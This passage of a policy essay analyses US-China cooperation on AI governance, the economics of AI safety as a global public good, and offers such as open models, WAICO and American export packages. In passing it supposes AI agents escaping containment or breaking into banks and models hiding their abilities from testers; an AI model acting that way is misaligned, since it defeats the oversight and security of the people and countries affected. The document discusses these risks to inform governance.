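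Singer also thinks the two sides could discuss safety testing without revealing much about their models. For instance, American experts could explain the general criteria for deciding who may use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, but withhold the methods they use to provoke dangerous behaviour. Both sides could discuss how to monitor agents to prevent them from escaping. He adds that neither country can yet test with confidence whether a model is safe, and that China's tests are less mature.

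The most useful details are often the ones a government would withhold. Engineers may learn little from a general conversation about monitoring that they could not read in a published report, while the prompts that expose a weakness would also help an attacker. Singer's approach therefore suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. It could also lead leaders to settle for a series of small announcements and put off the harder questions. Still, the incident channel agreed two weeks after his article is the kind of step he recommended, and the earlier, broader talks in Geneva produced nothing comparable.

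In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects Washington's hostility to global AI governance to give China more influence in international organisations but make those organisations less influential. The two powers would then need to deal with each other directly on the hardest problems, because neither can control the risks alone.

He sees room for cooperation on frontier safety, the most familiar area, and among other areas on testing standards and research on open-weight models, such as digital fingerprints that would show which model an attacker had used. But he points out that many dangerous uses of AI are also valuable to armies and spies. Either government might want a model that finds unknown software flaws, persuades foreigners to become informants or disrupts enemy AI. Both would like to keep these tools from criminals but are unlikely to give them up themselves.

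That distinction narrows what a deal could cover. The two governments could plausibly agree to keep pathogen-design tools away from terrorists, since neither would gain from a terrorist attack using a disease that crosses borders. But to ban the use of AI to find flaws in each other's networks, they would have to give up something they consider useful.

### Why agreement stays shallow

The two governments see the danger differently. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying writes that the American path treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal and relies on a few companies to reach it, while the Chinese path spreads AI through industry and public services. He adds that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. An American negotiator might therefore ask for limits on training the most powerful systems, which a Chinese negotiator might see as a plan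 to stop China from catching up. The experts are closer in their views than this suggests. Xiao and Singer both put cyberattacks and biological weapons near the top of their lists of dangers, and Yan Xuetong fears an AGI that escapes control.

Verification is harder still. Even if each government could inspect the software in the other's command centres, a promise of human approval might mean little, because an officer with three seconds to press a button can approve a decision without really making it. To verify commitments about AI models, a government would need to know which models exist, what they can do and whether the version in use is the one that passed the test. Sun concludes that nuclear systems are too sensitive to allow much openness for now. Singer's proposal to invest in verification tools is therefore sensible. Until those tools exist, the two sides can safely agree only on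 promises that they would keep anyway, or whose breach would do them little harm.

Domestic politics limits even modest promises. After the September summit, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think changing politics in Washington and new chip restrictions could strain the improved relations. Beijing objects to inspections, and it would also struggle to defend an agreement at home if it preserved the American lead.

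Each side also fears that its own restraint would help the other. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory would both be safer if they spent three more months testing each model. If only one waits, the other gains three months, so both may rush even though both would prefer that neither did. A deal can solve this problem only if each side can see that the other has slowed down, so the lack of verification makes the fear worse.

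Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict with the military understanding, which he said had nothing to do with competition. He may be right about that, but a rule on how fast to train a model or when to release it would strongly affect competition. The consultant George Chen suggests that the two sides may start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

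The two governments have so far agreed only to measures that require little sacrifice. Neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and both would want a warning if a rogue agent entered their power grid. The joint version of the two-power order requires larger sacrifices, such as delaying a profitable model or letting outsiders check one, and they have not yet made any.

### How a deal could spread

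A US-China agreement would bind only its signatories, because under international law a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A US-China rule could still reach other countries in three main ways.

The quickest way for Washington and Beijing to set rules for everyone is to attach conditions to supply. If the two governments agreed that sellers of any model able to help design a pathogen must check their customers' identities and keep logs, each could write this into its export licences. A laboratory in Brazil would then have to comply or go without the model. Nuclear exporters did something similar after India's 1974 test. Seven countries, including both superpowers, met in London to agree on conditions of sale, without giving the buyers a vote.

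The rule is weakest for open-weight models, because conditions of sale do not apply to downloaded copies. To make it work, Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from releasing the weights of their most dangerous models, which would limit a strategy that has won Chinese AI many users abroad. The United States would give up less, since its leading companies already keep their best models closed. China might reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously chips, which Washington has refused to negotiate over. Such a bargain would require each government to give up its favourite instrument, chip controls for Washington and open-weight releases for Beijing.

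The second route runs through the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese-led one that July, and each power co-sponsored the other's. Such resolutions show wide support but are not binding. The Security Council can bind all member states, as it did in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto, so Washington and Beijing would have to persuade Britain, France and Russia not to veto it. This is unlikely to happen soon because the present US government rejects global governance.

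Other countries might also copy the rule. Small regulators often do this when they trust a larger one's expertise. Many countries allow an aircraft to fly largely because the American or European regulator has certified it. But that trust can disappear quickly. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and many other countries also grounded it before the Americans.

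Copying would work best for tests. If American and Chinese experts agreed on a way to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a regulator in Kenya could use the method immediately and would still benefit from it if the two powers later quarrelled. Copying would work less well for prohibitions, because a country has little reason to adopt one that deprives it of something useful. Suppliers can impose a prohibition on unwilling buyers by making it a condition of supply, but buyers who resent the condition have a reason to look for another supplier.

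### Who gets a say

If two governments write rules for some 190 others, most of the people affected will not have consented to the rules. Vashistha's complaint about decisions made elsewhere is especially strong here, because a country that disliked one power's terms could no longer turn to the other. Sun anticipates the criticism and insists that cooperation is not meant to create a "G2", and that the two countries have a special responsibility because of their technical strength and influence. But that responsibility does not give them authority over the other countries exposed to the danger.

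The two powers may also agree on things that other countries have good reason to reject. Werbach notes that the Trump administration has moved closer to China on state use of facial recognition and combined databases, and suggests that Washington and Beijing could coordinate against efforts to limit these practices. The EU's AI Act restricts such practices and bans social scoring. A shared US-China rule would protect the two governments' powers and weaken protections that Europeans chose through their legislatures.

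Safety rules can also favour the powerful. A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models might prevent some attacks, but it would also remove the best alternative for countries that cannot rely on a foreign supplier. The ban might still be right if the danger were great enough, but the countries that lost this alternative would have a strong claim to help decide.

Defenders of two-party rules can reply that some risks will arrive before 193 governments can agree on how to handle them. The UN has discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years without producing a binding treaty. If a model that could help cause a pandemic were a year away, and only American and Chinese companies could build it, an agreement between their governments might be the only one possible in time. People in Ghana would benefit from that agreement even though Ghana had not voted on it, and a fairer treaty five years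 later might come too late to prevent a pandemic.

This argument is persuasive when the rule restrains the two powers. Ghana has little reason to object if Washington and Beijing make their own laboratories test models more carefully, and its only reasonable complaint might be that the tests are too weak. The argument is much weaker when the rule restricts what Ghana may buy or build, because urgency then becomes a reason to put the burden on others. Temporary rules can also become permanent. When the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely.

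The incident channel could easily include other countries. As it stands, the agreement would give Washington a way to warn Beijing if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, but it would not require either power to tell Nairobi if the same agent broke into a Kenyan bank. The two governments could promise to notify any country whose systems an incident affects, using the short form that Qi proposes, without revealing how their models work or slowing their research.

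## Which public goods AI governance needs, and who could supply them

A published warning about a rogue AI agent would be a public good, because every country could use it without leaving less for others. AI governance also needs other public goods, such as reliable ways to test models and confidence that no laboratory will let a dangerous system escape. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, count scientific breakthroughs and common regulatory practices among the main public goods.

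Economists expect public goods to be scarce because people can enjoy them without paying, which is known as the free-rider problem. A government that expects others to pay has a reason to wait, and if every government waits, they all go without. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains that a state can overcome this problem at home by taxing its citizens, but there is no world government to tax states. An international arrangement therefore lasts only if its members have their own reasons to keep to it.

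### How contributions add up

The amount of a public good can depend on the sum of all contributions, on the largest single contribution or on the smallest. Economists had usually assumed it was the sum before Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out the other two possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Barrett applied this idea to relations between states, and it extends to AI.

| What decides the total | Barrett's example | A counterpart in AI |
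|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | A safety technique that anyone may copy |
| The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gases | Pooled incident reports |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Containing dangerous systems |

Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of an asteroid that astronomers know will hit the Earth in 25 years. A single rich country would have reason enough to pay for deflecting it. Barrett notes that an American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind polio vaccines, and the rest of the world then used the results. Similarly, if one laboratory found and published a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities, everyone could use it instead of inferior methods. Such a method could come from a government, a company or a foundation.

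Waiting for someone else to supply a public good is especially tempting when only the best effort counts, because whoever comes second has wasted the money. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply tends to be worse in this case than when contributions add up, and milder when the weakest effort determines the outcome. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, found the same pattern in laboratory games.

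Developers and regulators learn a little more about how AI fails from each incident report. But a company that admits its agent broke into a customer's network may lose business, while its competitors learn from the report without that risk. The United States and China could supply many of the reports because their companies run most frontier systems, but they would miss some failures that occur only elsewhere, such as a medical model misunderstanding symptoms described in Swahili.

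SARS shows how reporting can fail. When it broke out in China in late 2002, the authorities kept it secret, and it later spread around the world within weeks. According to Barrett, the international health rules of the time required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. An AI agreement that listed only known types of incident would have the same gap. Barrett adds that the revised health rules still did not provide enough capacity to detect outbreaks. Similarly, a country that signs an AI agreement but has no staff who can recognise an AI failure will not report it.

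### A testing method for 52 states

Suppose a shared method for testing models costs 100 to develop. It is worth 130 to the United States, 120 to China and 4 to each of 50 other states, or 450 in all. None of the 50 would pay 100 to gain 4. Either power would come out ahead by paying alone, but each would prefer the other to pay, as their net gains show:

| | China pays | China waits |
|---|---|---|
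| **United States pays** | US 30, China 20 | US 30, China 120 |
| **United States waits** | US 130, China 20 | US 0, China 0 |

If both pay for the same method, one of them wastes 100, and if both wait, nobody gets it. *Book Review* (Anomaly, 2009), an assessment of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, likewise argues that even when one state could profitably supply a good alone, its leaders would rather let another country that can afford it pay.

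If the benefits were only 80 for the United States and 70 for China, neither would pay alone, although the method would still be worth 350 to the world. The two could fund it together, since their benefits add up to 150. If the United States paid 55 and China 45, each would be 25 better off, and the other 50 states would still get their benefit of 4 each without paying. European governments made a larger deal of this kind in 1953, when they agreed to share the cost of the CERN physics laboratory.

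The 50 smaller states could also pay for the method without either power, because it costs 100 and is worth 4 to each of them, or 200 in total. If they shared the cost equally, at least 26 would have to join before each paid less than it gained. Every member would be tempted to drop out and use the method anyway. A common budget would help, because 27 such states, the number in the European Union, would gain 108 in total, so an organisation that could spend on behalf of all 27 would have a reason to pay the full 100.

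Concentration makes the method easier to supply. If the original benefit of 450 were spread evenly over 52 states, each would gain less than 9, so none would act alone. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the good without help. He also argued that small groups cooperate more easily.

Barrett explains one reason with the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share. If one country stops cleaning up its pollution, the other can credibly threaten to stop too. When many countries share a good, stopping to punish one of them may hurt everyone else more than it is worth. Other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States stayed out, so their participation put little pressure on it to join.

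This arithmetic assumes that neither power minds the other's gain, which is doubtful for two rivals. Suppose the United States counts a quarter of China's benefit of 120 as a loss to itself. That loss of 30 cancels the entire US gain from paying alone. Rivalry can therefore prevent the supply of a good that either power could easily afford, especially when the good also helps the other side build better AI.

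### Containment and the least careful builder

Careful countries cannot make up for a careless one when containing a dangerous AI system. Suppose three countries can each build a system that might escape and spread through foreign networks, and their containment efforts rate 9, 9 and 2 on a scale of 0 to 10. Everyone is then protected only to level 2. Protection would stay at 2 if the two careful countries raised their efforts to 10, but would rise to 5 for everyone if the third raised its effort to 5.

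The two careful countries may therefore gain more by paying for safety in the third country than by spending the same money at home. Rich countries had a similar reason to help poor ones eradicate smallpox. International assistance totaled about $100 million over roughly ten years, and eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, more than all of that assistance. Barrett reports that voluntary contributions were still small and the campaign nearly failed.

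A campaign to eradicate a disease fails if even one country cannot do its part. The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, where health workers had to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people he had met. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. According to Resources, the world probably could not eradicate smallpox if it had to try now.

Containment requires effort from everyone who can build the system, but not an equal effort from every state. If only a few American and Chinese laboratories can build it, two governments can regulate all of them. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of a serious escape in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one escape that year is about 5 percent with five laboratories and about 39 percent with 50. An agreement that covered only the United States and China would therefore lose much of its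 value as more countries learned to build such systems. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would have the same effect much faster, because anyone with enough chips could then run it without the developer's safeguards.

Hirshleifer had reason to expect less free riding when the weakest effort determines how much of a public good everyone gets. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds one section of the sea wall. Anyone who builds a low section floods their own house along with everyone else's, and gains only the labour they save. A careless AI developer may gain much more, because it can reach customers before its rivals.

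*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry, but most of the losses would fall on its competitors, so each developer still has a reason to neglect safety. A legal requirement could therefore raise the companies' profits by preventing a disaster that would turn the public against all of them. The paper adds that good intentions would not solve the problem, because if several well-meaning developers each judge whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong.

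*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) tests whether fear of disaster would be enough to slow such companies down. It follows a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In the paper's model, two companies would both lose all future profits in a disaster, which becomes more likely as the leader moves further ahead of safety research. If the risk grows in proportion to that distance, a race can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability can. Each company keeps racing because it expects the other to. The model holds the speed of safety research fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the companies could spend money on speeding it up.

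*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers a more hopeful possibility, that developers and states would slow down if they could be sure others would too, which economists call an assurance problem. If that is right, better ways to check what a rival is doing might be enough. A developer that would race even against a rival it knew to be careful would also need a penalty for racing or a payment for stopping. Better checks are worth developing in either case.

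The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how penalties and payments can work together. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, paid developing countries for the extra cost of complying. An AI agreement could offer chips to countries that met a containment standard and withhold them from those that didn't. This might work on a third country that depends on imported chips, but it would not restrain the United States, which controls much of the supply and whose laboratories would be among those that most needed restraint.

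### A leader that shapes the good, or no leader at all

Even when one power has reason to pay for a public good, it will probably fund a version that suits its own needs. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000, only 10 percent of the world's health research money went to the diseases of the poorest people, which made up 90 percent of the disease burden. An American testing method might likewise check for cyberattacks in English and miss the errors that matter most to a clinic in Mali. Other states could still use it, but they might get only half the benefit of a method designed with them.

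A shared standard also becomes hard to leave. Barrett gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because people have learned to type on it, even if another layout would be better. If most regulators adopted one power's tests, companies would design their models to pass them, and a country that preferred other tests would have to persuade everyone to change. The power that provided the tests for free would gain influence over the rules. This is one way the premise that a lead can be turned into rules could come true without threats.

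The supplier might also include things other countries do not want. The Chinese safety benchmark that Wong and Fedasiuk describe tests how models handle "sensitive politics", which Beijing may consider part of safety and many other governments would call censorship. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover human rights and bans on some genetic technologies, where people disagree about what is good. Anomaly thinks the idea is appealing because everyone can recognise the benefit whatever their moral beliefs. A test for whether a model helps people make a pathogen probably meets that condition, but a test of its political answers does not.

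These are good reasons for other states to want a part in the design, but not to refuse a useful method that somebody else has paid for. In the example, each of the 50 smaller states could contribute 1 and still be 3 better off. Together they would cover half the cost, which would give them a much stronger claim to choose some of the tests.

The opposite danger is that nobody leads. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the disasters of the 1930s on the United States, which had replaced Britain as the leading power but did not take over Britain's role in supplying global public goods. Nye (2017) warned in *The Kindleberger Trap* that a rising China might repeat the mistake. He argues that small states have little reason to help supply these goods because their contributions hardly change the result, whereas the largest states can see the effect of theirs.

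Buti and Bertoldi (2026) think the danger has become more serious. In *The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap*, they accept that the two powers might avoid war by managing the world's affairs between them, but believe neither is ready to pay for public goods. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, likewise sees the United States giving up this role before China can fill it. A two-power order could then leave other countries with little influence and few of the benefits a leader is supposed to provide.

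This worry applies to some AI public goods more than others. Washington and Beijing both need ways to keep their own models under control, so they or their companies will probably pay for some safety research even if they care little about the rest of the world. They have much less reason to pay for incident reporting in poor countries or for tests in languages that few of their own citizens speak. Buti and Bertoldi hope that Europe and other middle powers will form coalitions to provide what the two powers neglect. The cost of the testing method partly supports this hope, since 26 small states could afford it. But coalitions cannot contain American or Chinese laboratories' models for them.

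Competition for influence can also lead the powers to supply more public goods. After the United States and China held their first official talks on AI in 2024, Gu (2024) proposed in *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion* that they work together on AI for education and medical research in developing countries, because they would find this easier to discuss than security. Gu argued that the United States had more private investment and China more young AI specialists, so each could contribute what the other lacked.

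Some of the results would be public goods, such as published findings about a disease. A tutoring service that runs on one supplier's computers would not be, because the supplier can cut off a school that stops paying or a country that falls out of favour. A rival power has more reason to offer the tutoring service, which wins customers, than to offer findings that the other power's companies can use.

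### Where the label fits AI safety

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask how much of AI safety really belongs in this category. Their 16-person team includes Scott Singer and researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, and the Carnegie Endowment was one of the partner organisations. They find candidates at three levels:

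- **Technology.** Safe and reliable systems protect people everywhere, and many developers can share the same evaluation tools and safety protocols.
- **Knowledge.** Research on what AI can do and how it fails becomes more useful as more people contribute to it.
- **Institutions.** A regulator can copy another country's procedures for responding to incidents without making them less effective there.

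The team distinguishes the public good from the resources needed to produce it. Everyone benefits if no AI system causes a disaster, but safety research needs chips, money and skilled people, which only one project can use at a time. A country might therefore be protected by research done abroad but be unable to do its own, and it would have to rely on others to assess how well protected it was.

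The team sees climate policy as both a model and a warning for AI governance. Developing countries feared that limits on emissions would keep them poor, and the UN climate convention recognised "common but differentiated responsibilities". AI rules could similarly place the heaviest duties on the countries whose laboratories create the most danger. But powerful states have also used climate negotiations to weaken duties that smaller, more exposed states wanted. Declaring AI safety a shared responsibility could likewise make it easier for the leading companies to avoid their own duties.

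**Nuclear safety** developed mainly through national rules. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to US improvements that later contributed to international standards. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that governments can begin with local problems, such as how to test a system, and build towards international rules. This avoids waiting for Washington and Beijing, but it relies on early accidents being small enough to learn from. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that safety measures are much harder to add after release. Chatham House thinks lasting cooperation on AI may come only in a crisis.

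The team draws on public health to argue for watching for danger everywhere, since a disease that starts in one country can reach all the others. They call for basic safety and monitoring wherever people develop or use AI, which goes beyond containment at the few laboratories that can build the most dangerous systems. Publishing a safety technique will not give poor countries the chips or engineers to apply it, just as knowing how to make a vaccine did not give them enough doses during the COVID-19 pandemic.

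The label "public good" fits least well where safety research also makes AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, research into how a model works internally can help engineers find hidden faults, but also build a stronger model. A government may then keep the research secret because it fears its rivals' AI more than it fears accidents. Companies have a commercial reason to do the same, and might invest less in safety if they expected to give the results away.

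The team thinks some safety work is easy enough to separate from capability work, including shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response plans. Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend, is much harder to separate. Testing includes both kinds of work. A checklist for documenting a test reveals little, but an attacker can use a very good test of hacking ability to choose which model to steal, and a developer can train on it.

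Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure for the sensitive work. An intermediary could tell every government that a model had failed a test for pathogen design, but share the prompts that exposed the failure with only a few institutions. The warning would still be a public good, but the prompts would become a club good. A regulator in Nairobi could act on the warning but could not check it without asking one of those institutions.

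## Do the public goods now on offer reduce dependence on the two powers?

A regulator in Nairobi who wants to check a warning about a dangerous model needs trained staff, a model to experiment on and enough computers to run it. China, the United States and the United Nations each offer developing countries some help with AI, and China calls its help public goods. Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, argue most fully that such goods can make poorer countries more independent. Xue Lan is a dean at Tsinghua University, and Chen Ying works at a state research centre on Xi Jinping Thought. Their article appeared in August on the theory page of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

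Like supporters of the two-power scenario, Xue and Chen start from the fact that core research is concentrated in China and the United States. When the International Monetary Fund scored countries' readiness for AI in April 2024, rich countries averaged 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. In the least developed countries, only 35 percent of people use the internet. Xue and Chen therefore want others to supply what these countries cannot yet make.

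They list four Chinese contributions: experience of adjusting AI regulation as the technology changes, open models, WAICO and training. Their argument is strongest where it links these contributions. A country that uses AI widely learns what goes wrong with it and so gets better at writing rules. Officials who understand the technology can also negotiate over international rules instead of just accepting them. If this is right, countries with access to AI will in time gain influence over it.

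Xue and Chen also write that a few technologically powerful countries must not dominate AI governance, but everything on their list comes from one of those countries. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, is more alert to this problem and warns against creating "new forms of technological dependency". It argues that developing countries need more than equipment, short courses and access to platforms. They also need their own computing, data governance, language models and safety-testing tools, an approach the report calls "capacity co-building". Xiao, in *China's vision for global AI governance*, takes a similar message from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which argued that the divide between countries is increasingly about who can shape AI, and no longer only about who can use it.

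That standard suggests four tests for any offer:

- Can the supplier withdraw it?
- Can recipients run it and change it themselves?
- Do they share in decisions about it?
- Does it narrow the gap between what they can do and what the leaders can do?

An offer can pass one test and fail another. For example, nobody can take back a student's degree, but the student had no say in the curriculum.

### Open-weight models

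A published model is closer to a global public good than almost anything else in AI, because copying does not use it up and its developer cannot recall it. Many licences also protect the user's right to keep using the model. Alibaba, for example, has released most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that is perpetual and irrevocable. But other licences exclude some users, as Meta's did for Llama 4, released in April 2025. It gave companies based in the European Union no right to use Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. That made the models club goods in law, even though Europeans could find copies online.

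One copy of Kimi K3 needs about 20 chips, which would cost several hundred thousand dollars, not including electricity and engineers. Researchers at Oxford counted only 32 countries, about one in six, with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. A government without chips can still rent them. If it uses an open model, it can switch hosts without changing the model, because many companies can host the same one. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access to a closed model.

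Recipients can also train an open model further on their own data, as Singapore did with Qwen for Southeast Asian languages. This works best when the original developer has already trained the model on plenty of text in the language. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2024) tested models in more than a dozen African languages and found that the best open model's score was only about 60 percent of the best closed model's. Models have improved greatly since then, but a developer in Hangzhou still decides how much Hausa or Amharic goes into the training data, and a team in Addis Ababa with little money can only partly make up for that choice through further training.

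Xue and Chen report more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. That is more than the world's population, so it cannot be the number of users. Companies often download a model again each time they start a new server, and engineers do so whenever they test one. Xue and Chen give no figures for hospitals, schools or ministries that rely on an open model, which would be much better evidence of access.

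Users of an open model have no formal say over what the developer builds next, whether it publishes the result or which languages the model supports. They have more freedom than subscribers to a closed service because they can alter their own copy, but this falls far short of being able to build the next model.

### China's training places and centres

In July 2026 China promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. It also promised AI application centres for six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Thirty countries are to start using a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu.

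Shared equally among some 130 developing countries, 5,000 places would come to about 38 each, or seven or eight a year. In 2024 China offered African countries alone 60,000 training places, in all subjects, over three years. Even so, with 38 trained staff, a small state's regulator could run its own tests of medical AI, which many governments cannot do now.

What the trainees learn will largely determine whether the training reduces dependence. Engineers can use statistics and model testing on any system, but those who learn to maintain a particular Chinese cloud platform have a reason to recommend it at home. Xue and Chen give no budget, curriculum or selection rules for the training places and don't say how many have been filled, though they were writing only a month after the promise. Fudan University announced a separate visiting-scholar programme for the Global South at the same conference,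 which Wu (2026) covered for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN in *World AI Conference*.

A training place is foreign aid rather than a public good, because only one official can take it and China can choose whom to invite. The aid is useful if the course is good. Graduates keep their skills even if relations with Beijing worsen, although they may leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

A flood warning from Mazu is a public good inside a country because it helps everyone who hears it on the radio, but the software behind it may still depend on Chinese updates and data. A weather service that can run Mazu on its own computers and check its forecasts against other sources would be much safer than one that receives finished warnings from abroad.

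### Votes, money and services in WAICO

WAICO had 38 founding members by November 2026, up from the 29 that signed in July, according to China's foreign ministry. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified WAICO's founding agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to ratify it, and the agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. The organisation was still being set up, so the agreement is better evidence of what it may do than its actions so far.

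Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through that agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include:

- a platform to match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them;
- cooperation on training, research and open-source software;
- the alignment of members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

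None of these requires China to give anyone a model, a chip or a training place. The matching platform sounds more like a marketplace, where members may have to pay for what they find.

The voting rules are more generous to small states. A council of all members decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision against China's wishes.

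WAICO could start work with only three members, and two would be enough to hold a meeting. One vote could then pass a decision, as Magliveras fears, only if the other member abstained and the rules did not count abstentions as votes. Otherwise both would have to agree, because two-thirds of two rounds up to two. His larger concern still holds, because if few other signatories ratify, China and one or two partners could set the budget and the rules of procedure before most members have a vote.

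WAICO's funding may also give China more influence than its single vote does. Members will pay annual contributions based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The council may also take their level of development into account. WAICO can earn revenue from projects and accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals, provided that the council approves the gifts and they don't distort the organisation's purposes. But a member that depends on a programme may hesitate to vote against the wishes of the country or company that pays for it. Magliveras could not give a budget, because the agreement leaves the details to financial rules that the council has yet to adopt.

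WAICO's work on standards will be the clearest indication of whether it reduces dependence. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body whose members include six of WAICO's first 29, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Common standards could let a Kazakh hospital combine products from several countries, which would make it less dependent on any one of them. But if Chinese engineers write most of the drafts, the standards may just describe what Chinese companies already sell. Wong and Fedasiuk see this danger in China's diplomacy, although a vote in WAICO would at least give members a way to object.

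If WAICO reserves its services for members, they will be club goods, although any state may apply to join and a member can leave with a year's notice. Any standards or research it publishes for all to use would be public goods.

### American export packages

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and the government support it wants.

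Support can include loans, guarantees, insurance, equity investment or feasibility studies. The order created no new fund for this and relied on existing agencies. One is the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries. In December 2025 Congress raised the corporation's ceiling for all projects, not just AI, to $205 billion. In February 2026 the White House also announced a Tech Corps, through which the Peace Corps would send technically skilled volunteers to help partner countries use American AI.

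These packages are commercial sales with public finance, and Washington does little to present them as anything else. They may still widen access faster than any other offer discussed here. A country without a data centre gets one, along with software to run on it and technicians to repair it, whereas an open model comes with no hardware.

But the supplier can withdraw much of what it has sold. Chips and frontier models remain subject to export controls, as foreign users of Anthropic's models learned in June 2026. Companies can also withdraw services without an American order. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara had paid for its licences, and neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored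 the services within days.

Buyers have no vote in the programme, but they can negotiate their contracts. A government might insist on keeping its data in the country, running an open model on the American chips, or receiving several months' notice before any service ends. Such terms would improve the offer a good deal, but they could not stop the US government from revoking a licence.

In *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, Zhang (2026) attributes the two powers' offers to different philosophies. Washington starts from security and organises cooperation through trusted partners and managed access, while Beijing starts from development and wants to spread the technology. Zhang works at the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank with Chinese funding, but acknowledges that each approach serves its own government's interests. The contrast is less clear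 in practice, because the US government wants to sell AI to as many partners as it can, and Chinese companies sell closed cloud services as well as publishing open models.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the safety report

Offers of technology don't settle who interprets the evidence about its dangers. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country. American and Chinese experts therefore hold at most four seats, a far smaller share than the two countries have of the world's chips or leading researchers.

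The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the panel, with the United States voting against. The panel presented preliminary findings in July, when the Dialogue first met in Geneva. It can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. It also has no power to enter laboratories, so it relies on published research and what companies choose to share.

All UN members can take part in the Dialogue, whereas most earlier international AI principles came from groups with more limited membership. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven such initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,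 said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

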